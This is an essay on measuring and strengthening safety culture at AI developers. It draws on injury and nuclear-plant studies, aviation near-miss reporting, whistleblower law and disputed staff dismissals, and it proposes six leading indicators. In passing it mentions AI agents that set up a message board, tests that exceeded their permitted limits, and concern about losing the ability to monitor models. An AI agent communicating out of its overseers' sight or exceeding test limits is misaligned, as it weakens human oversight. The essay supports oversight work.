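
Christian and colleagues found a stronger link between safety climate and injuries when injury data came from official records (−0.42) than when groups reported their own injuries (−0.21). This counts against the explanation that the link exists only because gloomy people both complain about their employer and remember more injuries, although only two studies used groups' own reports.

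Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted later survey answers slightly better than the answers predicted later injuries. The difference is too small to matter, but the link with past injuries fits the suspicion that a year with few injuries can itself improve the answers. Likewise, a bad score just after an accident may reflect news of the accident rather than any increase in danger. Surveys also go out of date, as they predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period afterwards.

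Whether staff thought management was committed to safety was the most consistent predictor of later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30. Safety knowledge was less useful. Christian and colleagues found that it correlated with safer behaviour (0.61), but its correlation with injuries was only −0.11, based on three studies with 461 people in total, and could have been due to chance. A developer that monitors safety through staff quiz scores would probably notice trouble late, if at all.

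The nuclear study is the closest of the three to AI because it looked at how well hazardous plants ran as well as at ordinary injuries. In the summer of 2010, 2,876 people rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average with 11 measures of performance in both 2010 and 2011. The overall score had a statistically significant link with 13 of these 22 results, compared with about one expected by chance.

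Some of the links did not last. Sites whose staff thought well of their training had fewer emergency shutdowns in 2010 (−0.46), but a year later the link was close to zero (−0.09). The rate of ordinary workplace accidents had no significant link with the overall score in either year, which fits the record-low injury rate at Texas City before the explosion. One group of questions was nearly useless because almost everybody agreed that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility, with an average answer of 6.54 out of 7.

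The study can't show that a better culture caused the better results. Its authors worked for the nuclear regulator and the industry's institute, which gave them unusually good data but also an interest in finding that safety culture matters.

AI developers survey their staff too, though the surveys that outsiders have examined were about productivity. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey to assess the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse, among other faults. By October, Anthropic staff were estimating in informal Slack polls that the company's latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A quick poll about safety would have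 the same weakness.

Managers in the nuclear industry, like the senior executives mentioned earlier, almost always rate safety culture more highly than their staff do, according to *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*. A gap is therefore normal, but if it grew from year to year, managers would have reason to ask what they are no longer hearing from staff.

### Why more reported mistakes can be good news

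In a study published in 1996, Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital units with how well their staff worked together. The units that rated their leaders and teamwork more highly had more errors on record, the opposite of what she expected. A second researcher, who had seen neither set of results, then interviewed the staff and found that some units discussed mistakes openly while others hid them for fear of blame. The better teams were apparently more willing to admit their errors.

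Eight units are too few to establish a general rule, and nobody knew how many errors each unit had really made. But the problem she found is common. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, because workers fear discipline or don't want to lose a bonus.

A rise in reported incidents can mean that staff are making more mistakes or that they are reporting more of them. A manager can distinguish the two by counting the same events in two ways, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. For example, staff at an AI developer might report 40 occasions in one quarter when a test exceeded its permitted limits. Auditors search a sample of logs and find 30 such events, of which staff had reported 12, or 40%. If staff reported the same share of all such events, there were about 100. Next quarter staff report 60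 events, including 20 of the 30 that auditors find. The share has risen to two thirds, so the estimated total has fallen to 90 even though staff reported more events.

The method assumes that staff and auditors find events independently, but both will notice the obvious ones, so the true totals are probably higher than the estimates. The estimates are still a much better guide than the number of reports alone.

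### Just culture and aviation's near misses

In a just culture, people can report honest mistakes without being punished, but they are still disciplined for recklessness. A useful test is whether a competent colleague in the same position might have done the same thing. If an engineer runs a hacking test on the wrong network because two networks have almost identical names, the company should rename them and thank her for reporting the mistake. If she knowingly switches off a monitor to leave early, discipline is reasonable.

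Being fair is harder when the whole team switches off the monitor and their manager has always known. Punishing the one person who admits it would teach everyone else to keep quiet. The manager is also a poor judge of the case, since the manager's own schedule may have made the shortcut attractive.

American aviation separates the people who receive safety reports from the people who can punish those who file them. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

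The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend them. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, has run the scheme since 1976. Its analysts read each report, may phone the sender for details, and then remove the name before sharing anything. The FAA also agrees not to fine or suspend someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, as long as it involved no crime or accident and the person has no recent violations.

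The scheme can reveal a hazard that no single airline would recognise. It can't measure how common the hazard is, because reporting is voluntary. No one can say how many crashes the scheme has prevented.

An AI version could work between teams within a company as well as between companies. At OpenAI, a small office that collected staff reports and had no say over pay or promotion could have told the people who led the July response about the May discovery of the agents' message board.

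### Protection for staff who speak

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put former staff's shares at risk. The agreements contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and forbade staff to say that the agreement existed. After the news site Vox published the terms, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former staff from the promise.

California's SB 53 now protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. They may also report violations of SB 53. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors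 and officers on the reports every quarter. An engineer in another department who notices a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers breaches of law.

Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond within three months. But the directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law, so it may not cover a practice that is dangerous but legal.

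Staff can report possible breaches of Anthropic's policy anonymously through a dedicated channel. The reports normally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves releases and so may have approved the decision being reported. Complaints about the officer must reach a director, which partly addresses this problem. Outsiders would learn more if Anthropic regularly published how many reports it received, how many it upheld and what it changed.

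### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company had been looking for the source of a September article about the design of its Astra model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, relaying The Wall Street Journal. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It suspected them of giving details of model designs to an outside researcher, partly in self-deleting messages.

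OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found misconduct beyond what the three had described publicly, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They said the company was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and declined to argue over the details in public.

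In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press or knowingly breaking any rule, and give a separate explanation for each of them. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, when the company was still working out its rules for such cooperation. Balesni was working with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he had senior support and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed. She says she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

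According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak also wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and that it gave this reason only verbally and without details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models.

It is unclear from the public record who is right. OpenAI has published no evidence for the breach, but a company can have good reasons for that, such as protecting former staff's privacy or its design secrets. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they can describe only the accusations they know about. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with METR. So far it has not, and on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors.

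The effect on other staff depends more on whether they can tell what is allowed than on who is right. A researcher who doesn't know why her colleagues lost their jobs may stop talking to outside evaluators, even about things OpenAI would want her to discuss. If staff raise fewer safety concerns in 2027, OpenAI's managers will find it hard to know whether staff are less worried or more afraid to speak up. SB 53 probably offers little help, because it doesn't list independent evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected disclosures.

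OpenAI could reduce the doubt without publishing secrets. The researchers addressed their letter to the board's safety committee, which could appoint someone independent to examine the evidence and say publicly whether it supports the dismissals. The company could also write down what staff may tell outside evaluators, as the researchers requested. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic House members have separately urged OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

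### What outside ratings and reviews can see

The best-known public rating is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave letter grades to seven companies, using public documents and a questionnaire for the companies. The index has no direct measure of culture, but it looks at signs such as whistleblowing policies. It noted that OpenAI was the only one of the seven to have published its policy in full.

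It is fair to reward that, since staff can't rely on a policy they have never seen. But a reader can't tell from the policy whether staff trust it, and the events of October 2026 could have damaged that trust without changing the document.

METR could see far more when it reviewed Anthropic's work in the autumn of 2026. It had about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

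*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report that only an insider could have found. The public version, released in August, said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. The public statement was not false, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it left out that doubt, much as the engineers' doubts about the foam strike were lost before Columbia's managers heard the analysis.

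Readers can't fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made checking harder but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. His argument is reasonable for research methods but would be much weaker for, say, the number of safety tests that a company finished late.

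Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that outsiders are ready to audit AI safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies rarely make structured claims that someone could verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but it applies less to auditing the organisation. An auditor doesn't need a theory of how models work to check whether staff answered an alert within 30 minutes.

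### Culture assessments on the nuclear model

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses small inspection findings to look for problems in a plant's safety culture. Inspectors who find a fault can record a likely underlying cause, such as poor control of maintenance work. If at least four findings in 12 months share a cause, and the NRC is not satisfied with the plant's efforts to fix it, it raises the matter formally. The NRC also tracks the safety allegations it receives from each plant. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight of Safety Culture* (Morrow, Thompson and colleagues, 2014) describes graded culture assessments as part of the same system, in which a plant with mild problems may assess itself but one with serious problems can expect an outside team.

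Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complains that the NRC's 2011 policy encourages plant owners to maintain a good safety culture but doesn't require them to. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2017) reports that too many of the NRC's own staff feared reprisals for speaking up.

At an AI developer, an outside team could run an anonymous survey, interview staff it picks at random, sit in on release meetings and read the records of recent decisions to continue or stop. The results could serve as the evidence on culture that the *Affirmative safety* proposal calls for.

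Whether this worked would depend on the terms of access. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, one of its four new assessors, stops Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That may be tolerable in a technical study of a model, but a culture assessment relies largely on what employees say, so the company could block its most important findings by declining to confirm them. Apollo is allowed to say when this has happened. Anthropic's terms for METR look better suited to assessing culture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR needs no prior approval to publish, and that Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some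 details of its models' architecture.

### Six leading indicators for an AI developer

A leading indicator is a measure meant to show rising risk before an accident. An AI developer could begin with these six.

| Indicator | Evidence for it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff who believe managers would delay a launch for safety | Perceived management commitment predicted injuries most consistently in Beus and colleagues' review | Hold the survey just after a popular delay |
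| Share of events found by auditors that staff had already reported | Edmondson's better hospital teams had more errors on record | Warn staff before an audit |
| Concerns that staff take to regulators, compared with those they raise inside | Nuclear sites with a weaker questioning attitude had more allegations | Frighten staff out of going to the regulator |
| Time from a severe alert to a pause | OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping tests on 19 July | Label fewer alerts as severe |
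| Share of planned testing completed before launch | OpenAI's staff described squeezed tests for GPT-4o | Plan less testing |
| Exceptions to the safety framework, especially repeated ones | NASA waived a launch restriction six times in a row before Challenger | Rewrite the rule so that nobody needs an exception |

Nobody has yet tested whether any of these signs predicts accidents at an AI developer. The survey question has the best statistical support, though from other industries. The evidence for the last three signs comes from individual cases in which the same weakness caused harm or nearly did.

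Most attempts to make safety figures look better can be detected from other records. If managers label fewer alerts as severe, an auditor can reread a sample of the minor ones. If they plan less testing, the planned hours will fall from one model to the next. Fear among staff is harder to detect because it reduces the number of concerns they raise both inside and outside the company, so a frightened workforce can look like a contented one. An anonymous survey run by outsiders is probably the best way to detect it.

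Companies should avoid paying bonuses for good results on these measures. Workers already hide injuries to protect their bonuses, and executives with a launch at stake would have more to gain from hiding bad results. Someone who doesn't run research or product development should give the board the figures and the records behind them.

Indicators based on small numbers will also give false alarms. If a company grants an average of four exceptions a quarter, chance alone will produce seven or more in about one of every nine quarters. With six independent indicators that each give a false alarm that often, at least one will look bad in about half of all quarters. Managers who treated every bad figure as a crisis would soon stop looking at the figures. They should decide beforehand which changes to investigate, and start each investigation by reading the individual cases. Seven exceptions for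 the same overdue test are a stronger warning than seven for unrelated reasons, which may be due to chance.
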